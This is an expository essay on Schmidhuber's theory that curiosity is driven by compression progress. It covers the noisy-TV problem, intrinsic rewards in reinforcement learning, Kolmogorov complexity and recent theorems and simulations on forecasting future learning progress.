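# Compression progress and curiosity as a universal value, and the noisy-TV problem

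## Prediction, compression and curiosity rewards: the basic ideas

Compression progress measures learning by the number of bits a learner saves when it finds a better way to compress data it already holds. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that people and machines are curious about whatever gives them such progress, and that the same drive explains science, art, music and jokes. Rewarding progress also offers a solution to what researchers now call the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a machine watches a television that shows only static, and earns a reward whenever the picture surprises it. Nobody can predict the next frame, so the rewards keep coming and the machine has no reason to look elsewhere. If it is rewarded for getting better at prediction instead, the reward stops, because static allows no improvement, and the machine should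 turn to something it can learn. Schmidhuber's curious system of 1990 was rewarded for prediction errors, and his work of 1991 replaced that with a reward for improvement. Experimenters have since seen many artificial agents get stuck on unpredictable noise.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A lossless compressor rewrites data as a shorter string of bits from which a reader can recover the original exactly. It saves space by giving short codewords to common events and long codewords to rare ones. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates this with eight horses that race many times. Their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for the four best and 1/64 for each of the other four. Reporting the winner with codewords of equal length takes three bits a race. The average falls to two bits if the favourite gets a one-bit codeword, the next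 three horses get two, three and four bits, and the other four get six bits each.

That code gives an event with probability *p* about −log₂ *p* bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Bédard derives this rule as the one that makes the average message shortest, and notes that information theory also calls this quantity the "surprise" of the event.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Encoding heads takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and encoding tails takes −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. Because tails is rare, the average is only 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per flip. With a fair coin, either outcome takes exactly one bit, so a record of fair flips does not compress.

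A codeword can't be 0.15 bits long, but arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole sequence at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps. For the biased coin, the method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the first nine tenths to heads and the last tenth to tails. It keeps the part that matches the first flip, divides that part in the same proportions for the second flip, and repeats this for each later flip. Heads, heads, tails leaves the interval from 0.729 to 0.81, whose width, 0.081, is the probability of that sequence. A binary fraction inside the final interval identifies the sequence, and a wider interval needs fewer digits. Rounding adds a bit or two to the entire message, however long it is.

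All this assumes that the person who designs the code knows the odds. Someone who believes the biased coin is fair will use one bit per flip. If she raises her estimate of heads to 60%, she uses 0.80 bits on average, and at the correct 90% she uses 0.47. If she is overconfident and estimates 99%, the average rises to 0.68, because each tails then takes so many bits. The code length of some data, which is the number of bits a given compressor needs to store it, therefore depends on the compressor as much as on the data. Over a record of 1,000 flips, moving from "fair" to "90% heads" cuts the code length from 1,000 bits to about 470. The 530 bits saved are compression progress, and she can make no more progress on this coin once her estimate is correct.

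Large language models learn to predict the next fragment of a text, and their training loss is the average of this same quantity, −log *p*, over the fragments that actually came next. Delétang and colleagues point out that the usual training procedure therefore already aims at maximum compression. They also measure compression with the size of the compressor included. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size. But a reader would need the parameters to unpack the text, and adding them at two bytes each brings the total to about fourteen times the original. If a curiosity reward ignored the model's size, an agent could copy its whole history into its memory, reduce the code length to zero and collect the maximum reward without finding a single pattern.

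A good compressor may not make a good predictor. A simple way to turn a compressor into a predictor is to halve the probability of each possible next symbol for every extra bit the compressor needs to store it. Predictors made this way have been rather poor, and Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) offer a reason in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They prove that predictors are equivalent, to within two bits, to compressors that preserve order, meaning that texts in alphabetical order stay in order after encoding. Without order preservation, the equivalence fails if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. In that case, an efficient program can compress some data as far as is theoretically possible, but no efficient program comes close to the best prediction of the next symbol in that data. Most curiosity rewards avoid this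 problem because they start from a predictor, and a predictor with a lower loss always yields a shorter code.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them and then halts, which is the limit on how far any compressor could shorten them. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. The first million digits of π also have a short program. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. For a long run of flips of the biased coin, the shortest program typically comes to about 0.47 bits a flip, the same figure as before, so even the best possible compressor typically does no better than someone who knows the odds. The choice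 of programming language matters little, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant.

No program can compute this quantity for every string. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program needs the instructions of the first, which have a fixed length, plus about 40 bits to write down the number one million. If that total is below a million bits, the second program prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If the total is not below a million bits, the same argument works with a larger number.

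Running every program from the shortest upwards until one prints the data does not work in general. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, some programs never halt, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that are merely slow. Such a search can still produce better and better upper bounds on the length of the shortest program, but Grünwald and Vitányi add that it cannot, in general, show whether the current bound is already a good one. In practice, people use an ordinary compressor such as gzip as a stand-in.

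A curious agent also can measure progress only with the compressor it has, which may miss many regularities. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A very short program generates them all, but a learner that looks for statistical patterns in a limited window of past digits will predict the next one no better than by guessing.

### Reward from the task and reward from learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximize the expected sum of future rewards. This sum usually multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its value.

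The method struggles when rewards are sparse. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, mention an agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before receiving any reward. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random. If the way out of the maze has ten two-way forks and any wrong turn ends the attempt, an agent choosing at random gets out about once in 1,000 tries, and its failures give it no information about what to change.

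One remedy is to add a second reward that does not depend on the task. Extrinsic reward is what the task or environment supplies. Intrinsic reward is what the agent computes from its own learning or experience. In the usual formula, which Hou and colleagues also use,

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β is a number that sets how much curiosity counts. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, traces the idea back to the psychologist Harlow, who observed in 1950 that monkeys would work at complex puzzles with no outside incentive.

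β is hard to choose. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers typically set it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning and the right balance may vary between tasks and stages of training. Leaving the bonus on also changes the problem the agent is solving, and according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a persistent bonus may pull the agent away from the best policy for the task. Some designs therefore reduce β as training goes on.

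Modirshanechi's (2023) university lecture, *Curiosity-driven exploration*, compares three kinds of intrinsic reward. Novelty rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. Surprise is −log *P* of what happened next, given the previous state and the action, which is also the event's code length. Information gain measures how much the observation changed the agent's predictions. The noisy-TV problem depends on the difference between surprise and information gain. An agent that seeks surprise is rewarded by the code length itself, while one that seeks progress is rewarded only by the reduction in code length from learning.

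In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for the improvement it expects them to bring, and retains what it learns. They argue that today's language-model agents do not meet these conditions. Such an agent can try many actions and read the results, but the function that turns its context into predictions stays fixed. They leave open whether some computation within the context could count as the required kind of learning.

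### Two kinds of uncertainty

A person who has just moved to a new town does not know how often the bus runs, but she can find out by watching the stop for a week. Uncertainty that more data would remove, like hers about the bus, is called epistemic. Her uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die is aleatoric, meaning that no amount of data about earlier rolls would remove it. Hou and colleagues describe the noisy-TV problem as a confusion of the two, in which the agent treats noise as something it has yet to learn.

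People can easily confuse epistemic error, which learning can remove, with aleatoric error, which remains. Suppose an agent predicts flips of a fair coin and of one that lands heads 90% of the time, and starts by assuming that both are fair. At first, its average error is one bit per flip for either coin. For the biased coin, 0.53 bits of that error are epistemic and will disappear once the agent has learned the odds, and the remaining 0.47 are aleatoric. For the fair coin, the whole bit is aleatoric. Because the average error starts out the same, the agent can't use a reward for error alone to identify which coin is worth studying. It has to try to learn and see whether its error falls.

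The boundary is less clear for a real learner than the definitions suggest. The digits of π are not random, but a learner that can never find the program that generates them cannot distinguish them from noise. Schmidhuber allowed for this when he described the flaw in his 1990 reward, which was that an agent may get stuck on noise or on anything else too hard for its own predictor.

### Three claims about the drive

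Schmidhuber (2007) begins *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* by postulating that intelligent agents "function or should function" in the way he describes. Claims about how agents function and how they should function need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

Anyone who says the drive describes curiosity is making a psychological claim, that people, and perhaps animals, seek out what they are learning to compress. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper proposes a test in which people try to anticipate sequences of events with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding this is. If he is right, the ratings should peak when predictions are improving fastest, and fall to zero when the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving.

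Researchers can test the engineering claim that the drive is a useful training signal by comparing agents trained with and without the reward. The 2008 paper's argument for this claim is based on limited computation. An ideal learner with unlimited time would find out whether curiosity helps. An agent with a fixed number of operations per second and few external rewards can't do this, so its designers should build curiosity in. The drive could be useful in training even if people are curious in some other way. Modirshanechi likewise separates the search for the best-performing reward from the search for the best model of human and animal behavior.

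The claim that compression progress is worth maximising for its own sake is an ethical one. It makes progress a maximand, a quantity to be made as large as possible. Schmidhuber comes near to this claim in the appendix to his 2007 paper, where he assumes "a priori that compression / explanation of the history is good" and puts aside the worry that curiosity may be dangerous. This is a reasonable starting point for someone designing a reward, but he gives no argument for it there. Success in psychology or engineering would not show that progress is good in itself. Pain explains a good deal of animal behaviour and is an effective means of teaching, but nobody infers that there should be as much of it as possible. Engineers who reduce the curiosity weight β as training proceeds are already treating curiosity as a means to something else.

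## Schmidhuber's theory: interest as progress in compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* describes a curious agent that stores everything it observes and does, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that record. The agent gets a reward for the bits it saves, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the actions expected to bring the most reward. Schmidhuber doesn't specify the compressor or the learning algorithm, because his claim is about what a curious agent pursues, and many different machines could pursue it.

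### From a stored history to a reward

Schmidhuber roughly calculates that a human brain could store a lifetime of observations. A life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, and the brain has some 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. If half of the synapses store raw memories at six bits each, the brain has room for about 10⁵ bits per second of life, comparable to a film at reasonable resolution. This doesn't show that brains do keep such a record. An artificial agent needs its old data because it can measure a saving in bits only on data it still has.

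The compressor might be a neural network that predicts parts of the record from other parts. Its score is the number of bits needed to describe the network and to correct its mistakes. Schmidhuber also gives a version that adds the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time lowers the score by one bit. Finding a way to compute a table a thousand times faster would then count as about ten bits of progress, even if the program were no shorter.

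The reward compares two compressors on one history:

*r*(*t*+1) = *C*(*p*(*t*), *h*(≤*t*+1)) − *C*(*p*(*t*+1), *h*(≤*t*+1))

Here *h*(≤*t*+1) is the whole record up to step *t*+1, *p*(*t*) and *p*(*t*+1) are the compressors before and after learning, and *C* is the number of bits a compressor needs for that record. Both terms must use the same history. Suppose the old compressor stored 10,000 observations in 4,000 bits, and the new one stores those and 1,000 more in 4,200 bits. If the old compressor would have needed 4,400 bits for all 11,000 observations, the agent has made 200 bits of progress. Comparing 4,200 bits with 4,000 would wrongly show a loss, because the two figures cover different histories.

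Running both compressors over a lifetime of data is slow, and it takes longer as the data grows. Schmidhuber therefore lets the compressor work separately while the agent goes on acting, and partly during "sleep". The agent receives the reward whenever a comparison finishes. If it sees something in the morning and only makes sense of it at night, the learning algorithm has to determine which of the day's actions led to the reward.

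Another difficulty is that once the agent has learned a regularity, the actions that revealed it no longer bring reward. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, uses a world of red and blue boxes to show that an agent can still learn from such a reward. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds white noise. Each red box gives reward only once, but an ordinary learner can find the rule "open the next unopened red box", which keeps bringing reward. Few environments are so orderly, and he concedes that traditional reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour when rewards fade. The ideal action selector he cites, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is not computable.

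An agent can also earn reward without collecting new data, by finding a better encoding of what it already has. On this account, a physicist who works through old measurements at her desk is as curious as one who builds a new experiment.

### Beauty as a short code, interest as its rate of change

Schmidhuber separates two things that people often run together. The beauty of some data *D* to an observer *O* at time *t*, written *B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)), depends on how briefly the observer can encode it. Interestingness is how fast beauty is growing:

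*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∼ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*

The 2008 paper has a slip here. It makes beauty proportional to the number of bits required, which would make static the most beautiful thing an observer could see, although every example around the definition goes the other way. In the 2010 paper, Schmidhuber defines beauty as the negative of the number of bits. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, a summary on the web, also gives the version for discrete time steps:

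*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) = *B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) − *B*(*D*, *O*(*t*−1))

Because *B* is minus the code length, this difference equals the code length before learning minus the code length after it. This is the reward formula applied to one piece of data instead of the whole history.

A fixed piece of data therefore holds a limited amount of interest for any one observer. Adding up *I* over every step of learning cancels the intermediate values of *B* and leaves the first code length minus the last. An observer who at first needs 1,000 bits to encode the data can save at most 1,000, however long she takes.

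### A pattern, a run of noise and a dark room

Suppose an observer sees the string 010101…, which she knows is 1,000 bits long, and that writing down any rule takes 20 bits. At first she treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Then she notices that the bits tend to alternate, and she gradually becomes more confident that they do.

| What she has learned | Code length | Beauty *B* | Interest *I* of this step |
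|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | −1,000 | – |
| The next bit differs from the last 75% of the time | 436 | −436 | 564 |
| It differs 95% of the time | 95 | −95 | 341 |
| It always differs | 21 | −21 | 74 |
| Nothing further | 21 | −21 | 0 |

The string is most beautiful at the end, when it no longer interests her. It interested her most when she first saw that there was a pattern, although she still needed 436 bits to store it then.

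If the observer instead sees 1,000 random bits, each bit matches the one before it about half the time. A 20-bit rule about alternation would therefore save nothing, and other rules almost certainly do no better. Her code length stays at 1,000 bits and her interest stays at zero, however long she looks.

A camera in a dark room records 1,000 zeros. To an agent that has never encountered darkness, the zeros are as interesting as the alternating string. It learns that the next bit is always 0, and its code length falls from 1,000 bits to about 20. Another hour in the dark then adds almost nothing to the code, and the agent has nothing left to compress. Schmidhuber calls such a history "soon totally predictable". The "soon" matters because the room is dull only to an agent that has learned what darkness is like. Beauty is then close to its maximum in the dark room and at its minimum in front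 of the noise, but it has stopped changing in both places, so an agent rewarded for changes in beauty has reason to leave.

Schmidhuber's theory can sound very similar to that of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, who describe agents that choose actions to reduce their own prediction error. They anticipated the obvious objection, which Schmidhuber quotes: "I should retire to a dark room and cover my ears." Schmidhuber's agent, by contrast, gets no reward for staying where every prediction comes true, so he needs no extra assumption to explain why it would leave the room.

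### Four versions, 1990 to 1997

Schmidhuber reached the compression formula after building several simpler systems. In 1990 he used one recurrent neural network (a network that carries information forward from step to step) to predict the agent's inputs, and another to choose its actions. The second network's reward was proportional to the first one's errors. He expected boredom to need no separate mechanism, since the predictor would make fewer errors as it learned and the reward would shrink. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) recognised that noise would trap this agent. He also noted that a sensible agent would learn easy regularities before much harder ones, but that the size of an error does not show how hard it will be to remove.

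Schmidhuber's 1991 design rewards expected improvement in the predictor, and he describes two ways to build it. In one, an extra network estimates how reliable the predictor is in each situation, and the reward is the change in that estimate. In the other, an extra network learns to forecast how the predictor's output will change through learning, and the reward is the absolute size of the forecast. On coin flips, heads shifts the predictor's output slightly one way and tails shifts it back. The average change is close to zero, so the forecast and the reward are too.

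Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who later built robots on a similar principle, objected that comparing a learner just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance fluctuations. Schmidhuber replied that the 1991 system was designed to handle these fluctuations, because small changes cancel each other. His reply is right for the forecasting network, provided it averages the changes before taking the absolute value.

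Schmidhuber tested the 1991 agent in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The predictor's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. This is encouraging, but random exploration is a weak baseline. He also counted errors only on the fixed reactions, so an agent could avoid the random states without increasing its measured error.

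Even when a state's outcomes are random, an agent can learn their odds. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) built an agent that counts how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and uses the proportions as its estimates. Its reward is how far a new observation moves those estimates. They tried three measures of this change, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of the new estimates from the old. If the new odds are right, this divergence is the average number of extra bits per event that keeping the old odds would waste. Moving from "fair" to "90% heads" gives 0.53 bits per flip, the same saving as in the coin example.

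Storck and colleagues' smaller test world has ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states every action has a fixed result, and in the tenth each action leads to one of the ten states at random. The agent eventually learns to go straight to the random state from any other state, because nearly everything left to learn is there. It learns this slowly. After 1,024 trials its model was much worse than one built by random exploration, and after 8,192 the two were about equal. After 262,144 trials the agent's error, measured by relative entropy, was about a third of random exploration's. In a world of 100 states and 100 actions, the agent needed 26 million trials to get close to the true statistics, and random exploration needed 1.6 billion.

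This agent seeks out randomness, as the 1990 agent did, but its reward shrinks. Under the simplest of the three measures, which adds up the absolute changes in the estimates, the hundredth visit earns about a hundredth of the reward of an early one. The reward never quite stops, because the estimates keep fluctuating around the right values and this measure counts each fluctuation as progress. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a million visits add up to only about 14 times the first reward, and a curious agent with anything else to learn would have left long before then.

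The counting method finds only patterns that show up in the frequencies it counts, so it misses the rule behind the digits of π. If all ten digits are equally common, each takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to encode, and a million digits take 3.32 million bits. An agent that counts digits learns that they are about equally common and makes no further progress. A program that computes π fits into a few thousand bits, so an agent that discovered it would save nearly all of those 3.32 million bits at once. Schmidhuber states as a fact that every block of digits turns up in π as often as it would in a random sequence, which mathematicians expect but have not proved. His argument requires only the weaker claim that a learner with a short window finds no bias it can use.

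In Schmidhuber's 1997 version, the agent searches through programs. Two modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain, write programs in a language that allows loops and recursion. One module proposes an experiment, which is also a program, and bets on the result. The other can decline, or accept by predicting a different result. After the experiment runs, the loser gives the winner some of its intrinsic reward. A module that can compute the digits of π could win reward from one that guesses, until the second module learns to compute them or stops accepting the bet. Neither can expect to gain by betting on static, where every guess is equally good. Running a program also takes time in which a module could be earning reward, so the design discourages experiments that take long to yield any, whereas the earlier versions ignored the time and effort of learning.

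Schmidhuber acknowledges that this system is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour, and that none of the four measured progress on the whole history. They used recent data because using the whole history was too slow. He notes that a decline on older data can then go unnoticed. An agent could learn one thing, forget it while learning another, and earn the first reward again by relearning. Under the 2008 formula, the forgetting would count as a loss because the old data are still in the test. The experiments of the 1990s are therefore evidence about rewards similar to compression progress, rather than about compression progress itself, and much the same is true of modern agents that earn rewards for learning progress.

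### Music, art, science and jokes

Schmidhuber explains the arts using both beauty and interest, but faces using beauty alone. An observer who has seen many faces can store one prototype and encode each new face by its differences from it, so faces that are symmetrical or close to the prototype need few bits. He thinks people's prototypes shift because they see their own faces in the mirror every day, and that this explains why many people prefer faces similar to their own.

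According to Schmidhuber, a listener choosing her next song should pick one with a regularity she does not know yet but can learn quickly. She has nothing left to learn from a song she has just heard ten times in a row, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds like noise to her. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners find its structure hard to detect, and people who have studied its principles tend to like it better.

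Schmidhuber uses his own drawings to demonstrate the theory. One shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower, and every line in it is part of a circle. The frame is a circle, and its leftmost point is the centre of another circle of the same size. Wherever two equal circles touch or cross, he puts the centres of two more, one of equal size and one half as large. There are few big circles and many small ones, so an arc of a big circle takes few bits to specify, and he drew the picture mostly with big arcs. He reports that most viewers soon notice that the curves fit together, but few can state the rule. He makes no sharp distinction between artist and viewer, since both are rewarded for finding the regularity. He says he found it extremely rewarding to discover such designs after hundreds of failed attempts.

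Scientists do the same thing with experiments. Newton's law of gravity is short, and anyone who has it can store records of falling objects in far less space. General relativity saves more bits because it explains deviations that Newton's law leaves as exceptions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings of this kind. In his view, the main difference from art is that scientists write down exactly what made the data simpler, while someone moved by a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which of her memories now fit together.

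Schmidhuber's example of a joke is that the "Four Big F's" drive all organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word takes extra bits to encode because the reader expected another F. A moment later she sees which F-word it replaces, and the code gets shorter because the ending now fits with what she already knew. Schmidhuber says the fun is this quick shortening. If the list ended in "cardboard", the surprise would be greater, but nothing would connect the word to the rest, so the code would not get shorter. He sees the same pleasure in learning a skill. He taught himself to juggle three balls when he was over 25, first for one second, then two, then four, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

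Some of these accounts can be tested. Schmidhuber's proposed test with hidden patterns could use melodies. Interest in a learnable melody should rise and then fall as a listener gets to know it, while a random series of notes should never become interesting. People who are taught how twelve-tone music works should come to enjoy it more than people who take an equally long course on something else. Trained listeners already like Schönberg more than untrained listeners do, but this is weak evidence, because people who enjoy such music are more likely to study it. The theory also correctly predicts that a joke is less funny the second time, but so does any theory in which jokes depend on surprise.

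Other accounts only restate familiar facts. Saying that a good song is unfamiliar enough to surprise and familiar enough to follow only describes the songs people like, unless someone can specify beforehand how much is enough for a given listener. That would require an independent estimate of her compressor, which Schmidhuber doesn't have. Without one, he can suppose that her compressor was improving during any song she turns out to like. Likewise, the account of science fits every successful theory in the history of physics but does not predict which experiment physicists will want to do next. The account of jokes doesn't explain why they are funny, since working out the pattern in a bus timetable also saves bits but doesn't make people laugh.

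The theory is harder to test because it defines beauty and interestingness as separate quantities. Schmidhuber reports that people who understand the circle drawing appreciate it more, which fits his definition of beauty. If they had lost interest instead, that would have fitted his definition of interestingness. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which of the two a rating is supposed to measure.

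### No ideal mixture of order and surprise

Earlier writers, including George Birkhoff in the 1930s and later Max Bense, tried to explain beauty mathematically by looking for the right ratio of order to complexity, or of expected to unexpected information, in the work itself. Schmidhuber denies that such a ratio exists, because he thinks a work's value depends on what the observer learns from it.

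In a 1,000-bit string whose first half alternates and whose second half is random, the mix of order and randomness is the same for every observer. An observer who has never met an alternating pattern, and who uses 20 bits to encode the rule as before, will shorten her code from 1,000 bits to 521. Someone who already knows the pattern will save nothing. No property of the string can account for this difference. People with similar backgrounds might still all find a medium level of difficulty interesting, since they already know the very easy things and the very hard ones are beyond them. On this theory, that agreement would be a fact about the group, and it would change as they learned.

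### The limits Schmidhuber sets

Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many intelligent systems is to solve problems that come from outside, so he does not present curiosity as the purpose of every system. In arguing for building curiosity in, he assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with those problems. Storck and colleagues mention one environment in which exploration helped an agent collect external reward and another in which it slowed the agent down. Schmidhuber grants that anyone can design a world where curiosity makes things worse, but he is betting that the real world is "benign enough".

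Schmidhuber also expects curiosity to give way to other drives once there is nothing left to learn in an environment, because the intrinsic reward falls to zero while the need for food returns every day. He is modest about the machines he had built by 2010. After a few hours of experience in simple artificial worlds, they produced patterns that were new to their own small predictors but might contain nothing new for an adult.

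Finally, Schmidhuber excludes pleasures that come from external reward. A hot bath on a cold day can feel beautiful because it brings the body to the right temperature, and a song can seem beautiful to someone who heard it during her first kiss. He says his theory is not about these feelings, nor about the praise and money that some artists want. The exclusion is reasonable, since nobody expects one drive to explain all enjoyment. But it also gives him an answer to the most obvious counterexample, a song that someone has played hundreds of times and still loves. If she is making no more compression progress on it, he can attribute her pleasure to old memories. The song would be evidence against his theory only if a test showed that she had no such memories and had stopped learning anything from it.

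## Whether future progress can be predicted: theorems and simulations

Schmidhuber's agent has to choose what to study before it can measure how many bits the learning saves. His 2008 design leaves predicting the savings to the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which can base its predictions only on past rewards.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) gives three reasons why such forecasts are hard to learn. What interests an agent changes as it learns, so old rewards are poor evidence about new ones. Each example for the forecaster takes a lot of computation, since measuring how much progress a dataset offers may require a full training run. And when a model improves after training on many batches of data, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Calculating the best plan directly is usually impossible too, because the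 computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

They therefore look at a simpler clue, the agent's past progress on the same object. They also redefine "interesting" as the progress that further work should bring, rather than the progress an observer is making now. The new definition is closer to what people usually mean by the word.

### Code length against running time

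Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*ʳ(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string *x* within *r* steps. Allowing more steps can shorten this program but never lengthen it. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's set-up, *x* is the agent's compressed history followed by the new object, so an object also gets credit if it helps to shorten the history.

Suppose an astronomer's record of a planet's positions takes 10,000 bits. With made-up numbers, its profile might look like this:

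| Steps allowed | Shortest program | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 thousand | 10,000 bits | Prints the record as it stands |
| 100 thousand | 6,000 bits | Stores each position as a change from the one before |
| 1 million | 2,500 bits | Computes the orbit from the law of gravity and stores only the measurement errors |
| 1 billion | 2,500 bits | The same |

Each drop in code length represents a discovery that becomes available with the amount of computation at which the drop occurs. An agent that has gone from a million steps to a billion without another drop has to decide whether to continue.

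### What the theorems say

The theorems measure effort in bits instead of steps. They divide the code for *x* into a model, which is a set of strings that includes *x*, and an index that picks *x* out of the set. The set of all 10,000-bit strings takes few bits to describe, but the index then takes 10,000. A set that contains only *x* needs no index, but describing it takes as many bits as describing *x*. Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set and shorten the index by one bit, which leaves the total length unchanged. The total drops when the bits added to the model shorten the index by more than the number added.

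The stagnation length is the number of bits by which the models have grown since the last drop. Suppose the last drop for a 10,000-bit string came at a 500-bit model with a 2,000-bit index, for a total of 2,500 bits, and no model shorter than 600 bits does better. The stagnation length is then 100 bits.

The chance of another drop depends on a prior, which gives the probability of each string before the agent has seen any of it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, using the example of a monkey at a keyboard. Under the Length Prior, the monkey types the string itself, so all strings of the same length are equally likely, whether or not they contain a pattern. Under the Algorithmic Prior, it types a program, which a computer runs. A program that is one bit shorter is twice as likely to appear, so strings produced by short programs are common, however long those programs take to run.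 Under the Speed Prior, the monkey must type a time limit before the program, and doubling the running time halves the program's weight.

For the Length Prior, they prove that the chance of a further drop is about 2 to the power of minus the stagnation length. In the example, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The proof works by counting strings. If no better model than the 500-bit one exists, only the 2,000 bits of the index can vary, so about 2²⁰⁰⁰ strings fit. If a better model exists, it has at least 600 bits and the whole code is shorter than 2,500 bits, which leaves fewer than 1,900 bits for the index. These cases together cover only about 2¹⁹⁰⁰ strings.

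The Algorithmic Prior gives the same exponential decline, but makes a further drop likelier and larger. Strings whose final code is ten bits shorter are about 1,000 times rarer, but each is also about 1,000 times as probable. These effects cancel, so every final code length between 600 and 2,500 bits is roughly equally likely, and the average saving, if there is a drop at all, is 950 bits. Under the Length Prior it is about two bits. The drop itself is also about 1,900 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior. If *k* is the current code length and *t* is the size the models have reached, the Algorithmic Prior predicts more progress than the Length Prior by a factor of about

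(*k* − *t* − 1)(*k* − *t*) / 4.

This is the quadratic advantage that Herrmann and Schmidhuber report. The result assumes that *k* is much larger than *t* and the stagnation length is much larger than the logarithm of the string's length. In the example, the advantage is a factor of about 900,000, but after 100 bits of stagnation, the Length Prior's forecast multiplied by that factor is still a tiny fraction of one bit.

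The Speed Prior predicts practically no further progress, because any further drop would need a program that runs enormously longer. Under the other two priors, the prediction depends almost entirely on the time since the last drop, not on the size or number of earlier drops. Many practical methods instead rely on the size of recent progress.

These results are less precise than the formulas suggest. The string counts are accurate only to within some fixed power of the string's length, which for 10,000 bits could mean a factor of 10,000 or even 100 million. A chance of one in 10³⁰ remains negligible after such a correction, but the agent can conclude nothing from a stagnation of ten bits. The quadratic advantage is also small enough for the correction to erase. The proof cancels the two priors' corrections against each other, but the priors give different weights to the possible continuations,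 so the comparison, though plausible, needs the extra assumption that the corrections are about equal.

The conversion from bits to running time is a bigger problem in applying the theorems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function, the largest number of steps a program of a given length can run before it halts, which grows faster than any computable function. Even a very short program can run for a billion steps, so the planet's whole profile fits into the first few dozen bits of the scale, where the corrections outweigh everything else. The theorems describe running times that no physical computer could reach, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge. They therefore don't imply that an agent's chances halve whenever it doubles its running time.

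### Running every short program

Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested whether the pattern holds at realistic running times by simulating three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. In each system, they ran every program up to a certain length, stopping any that had not halted after 100,000 steps.

A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a word and appends a string that depends on the first deleted symbol. They tried all sets of rules with a combined length of up to 13 symbols, about 120 million programs, always starting from the word "aaa". Rule 110 is an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A program was a starting pattern of up to 25 cells on a ring of 512, which gave about 34 million programs. A program halted when the ring returned to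 an earlier state, and that state was its output. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions. They left out the one that reads input and ran all of the roughly 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

Some outputs came from several programs, with the shorter programs taking longer to run. Each of these outputs has a real profile of code length against running time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber weighted the outputs by each prior and calculated how much shorter the program would still become, on average, after a given number of steps without a drop in code length.

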